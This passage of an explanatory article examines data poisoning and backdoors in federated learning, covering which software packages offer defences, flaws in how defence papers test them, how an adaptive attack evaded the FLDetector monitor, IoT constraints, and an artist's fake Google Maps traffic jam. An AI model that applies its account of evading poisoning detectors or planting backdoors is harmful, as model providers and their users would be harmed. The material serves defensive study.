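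The version of the study posted in March 2026 is unfinished. It still contains a note from one author to another and some empty citations. It leaves out the results for untargeted attacks, although the software includes them, so its general claim that researchers overstate the danger of poisoning rests on backdoors alone. It also doesn't specify the triggers or how much of each malicious client's data was false, so other researchers would have trouble repeating the tests exactly.

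### What the available software offers

A company that doesn't build its own federated learning system can choose an existing software package. Of the fourteen that Chen and colleagues compared, only three list protection against poisoning. IBM's package offers Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the university-built Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. The packages from Google, Microsoft, WeBank, Huawei, OpenMined, ByteDance and Baidu list none.

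Some of the fourteen packages only simulate training for research. Eight can run real deployments, and of these, only IBM's and Alibaba's list a defence. By contrast, all fourteen offer at least one way to protect privacy.

A missing entry doesn't prove that a system in use is unprotected, since a company can add its own checks. Twelve of the packages offer differential privacy, which can hide a person's contribution only if that contribution has a maximum size. When the server enforces this maximum for each update, it also helps against poisoning, because this is the defense known as norm bounding. If the phone enforces the maximum, an attacker who controls the phone's software can ignore it.

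Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a plain average was the only aggregation rule used in practice. That is out of date, because Google has since added differential privacy to all Gboard language models trained on user data. The worst case in their table, forged updates of any length with a plain average, therefore probably describes Gboard poorly today. It may still describe a small app whose developers installed a standard package and left the default settings unchanged.

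### Why defence papers can mislead in both directions

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that propose defences, then tested how common experimental choices affect the results. The percentages in the last column are accuracies.

| Choice | Share of papers | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on MNIST digits | About 30% | With the trimmed mean, an attack cost less than 1 point on digits but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10 |
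| Giving all clients similar data | About 50% | On pictures of clothing, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| One training step per client in each round | About 40% | An attack on digits cost 15 points, compared with 2 points for federated averaging |
| No test with many devices | 76% | With over 300,000 users, an attack had no effect below 2% compromised clients |
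| Using only simple attacks | About 40% | An attack designed for FLDetector went undetected |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Accuracy for some clients was far below the overall figure |

Some of these choices make a defence look better than it is. Handwritten digits are so easy to learn that a model may withstand an attack even without the defence. When devices hold similar data, their honest updates resemble one another, so forged ones stand out. Tests that use simple attacks, such as sending random numbers, don't show how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

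FLDetector looks for malicious clients by comparing each update with the server's prediction. Khan and colleagues had the malicious clients calculate the same prediction and add a change small enough to look normal. With federated averaging on the digits dataset, FLDetector then missed every malicious client, whether they made up 5% or 20% of the total. It had found all the malicious clients in an earlier test with an ordinary attack.

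Other experimental choices also exaggerate the danger. If each client takes only one training step per round, the model needs many more rounds, which gives the attacker more time. In the FedRecover experiments, a digit model was trained this way for 2,000 rounds, and an attack reduced its accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used federated averaging and needed only 50 rounds. The same attack reduced their model's accuracy from 98% to 96%.

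An attack can also harm some users much more than others, and an overall score may not show this. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training photos from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was 27%. Accuracy on the class that kept all its photos was still 64.3%. A similar effect on a keyboard could give people who write in a less common language much worse suggestions while barely affecting those who write in a widely used one.

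The test with many devices most closely resembles word prediction on a keyboard. Khan and colleagues trained a next-word model on posts by about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server picked 50 users and averaged their updates. With 20% of users compromised, the attack of Fang and colleagues did considerable damage. Khan and colleagues give two different thresholds below which the attack had no effect, 5% in one sentence and 2% in another.

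If 2% of users were compromised, about 64% of rounds would include at least one of them, so the forged updates evidently did no lasting harm even when they reached the server. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, found some damage with only 0.01% of clients compromised.

Khan and colleagues point to this difference and recommend using data collected from real users. Differences in the attacks and servers may matter just as much. Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed forged updates of practically unlimited length. In the Stack Overflow experiment, the server used Adam, a method that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent changes, so a single huge value cannot produce an equally huge step. The result is good evidence that one known attack fails under those conditions when the share of compromised devices is small, but it doesn't show that averaging can withstand every forged update.

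The two studies are not fully independent, because Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr worked on both. Khan and colleagues do not dismiss small experiments, which remain relevant for hospitals, banks and other organisations. Their findings are consistent with both views in the dispute. A determined attacker with a large share of clients would probably defeat many published defences, but many published attacks would probably fail against a large system where the attacker has a tiny share.

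### Household and industrial devices

Phones are fairly uniform compared with the cameras, sensors, meters and machines that make up the Internet of Things. DIPPER Lab, a research group at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, reviewed 140 studies of poisoning defences for such devices. Most current defences combine several methods, but many assume that all devices are of the same type and have perfect network connections, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

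Suppose a factory trains a shared model on 100 sensors, and 30 older ones often lose their connection. If only half of the older sensors reach the server in one round, 85 updates arrive. Ten compromised sensors with good connections then supply 11.8% of the updates instead of 10%. A trimmed mean that removes the highest and lowest 10% of values would no longer remove all of theirs, even though the operator estimated the number of attackers correctly.

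Weak devices also limit the possible defences. A cheap sensor may lack the memory to store earlier models for a BaFFLe vote or the computing power to prove that its update is short enough. If the server can see the updates, it can still apply norm bounding without extra work on the device. DIPPER Lab also criticises weak assumptions about attackers and unrealistic measures of success, much as Khan and colleagues do for federated learning in general.

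### The traffic jam made with 99 phones

In a well-known case outside the laboratory, ordinary phones falsified a result that many people share. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert publicised a work in which he pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand phones through Berlin. According to The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020), the phones reported their locations and movement to Google, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam that did not exist.

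Weckert's 99 phones each had their own SIM card and were using Google Maps for navigation, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). He did not have to break into the phones or alter the app. The phones really were moving at walking pace, but Google Maps wrongly counted them as 99 slow vehicles. Attestation would not have helped, because the hardware, software and reported locations were all genuine.

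When Weckert's cart stood still, no jam appeared. Google's software may have ignored stationary phones to avoid mistaking parked cars or people in a café for traffic. Weckert learned by trial and error that he had to keep moving, because the map showed him the result of each attempt. Someone who feeds false data to a model in training usually has no such feedback.

The map was vulnerable because it needs a separate estimate for every street. Suppose 20 real cars are travelling along a street at 50 km/h, and 99 phones move along it at 5 km/h. If the service simply averages the speeds, it gets

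$$\frac{20\times 50+99\times 5}{119}\approx 12.6\text{ km/h}.$$

The median would be even worse, 5 km/h, because most of the vehicles are false. Limiting extreme values would not help either, since 5 km/h is a normal speed in a real jam. Google's actual method is surely more complicated, but any method that relies mainly on phones has difficulty when nearly all the phones on a street belong to one person.

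In a model trained by a billion phones, the same 99 devices would make up about one in ten million of the participants. If the server chose 5,000 phones at random in each of 10,000 rounds, it would pick one of the 99 about five times in total. If it also limited the length of updates, their effect would be negligible. Weckert's cart is therefore weak evidence about the danger to a large keyboard model.

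An attacker with a tiny share of all users can still have a large share of the small group that a particular result depends on. If a company trains a separate model for a language with 100,000 users on this app, 99 phones are about 0.1% of the total, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for data poisoning. A statistic about a rare word or a single neighbourhood may depend on even fewer people.

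False traffic reports should also lose their influence soon after the phones leave, because traffic information is useful only if it is recent. A trained model can keep what it learned for some time after the devices stop taking part. But a false jam can affect people at once, whereas a new model is normally tested before it reaches users. Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks* describes how a false jam can send drivers along another route.

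### Why an attack might remain unknown

The three studies, by Shejwalkar, Chen and Khan and their respective colleagues, all base their conclusions on simulations. None describes a confirmed case of poisoning in a federated model that people were using, and the known uses of the XCPE botnet don't include one either.

The lack of a case in these studies is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack could be hard to recognise. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot reliably tell that it could have reached 85%. The provider may blame difficult data or a poor model design. A backdoor is even harder to notice, since ordinary users may never enter the phrase that activates it.

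Chen and colleagues recommend that providers watch for sudden changes in accuracy during training as well as checking the final result. Such monitoring could reveal attacks like the divided trigger on the shopping records, which ruined ordinary accuracy, but it would be less useful against the backdoors that worked on text with little loss of accuracy.

Secure aggregation and the removal of device identifiers protect users' privacy, but they also leave little evidence of which device sent which update. A provider may therefore investigate an error in its model and still be unable to tell whether it came from an attacker, a software fault or the unusual habits of honest users.
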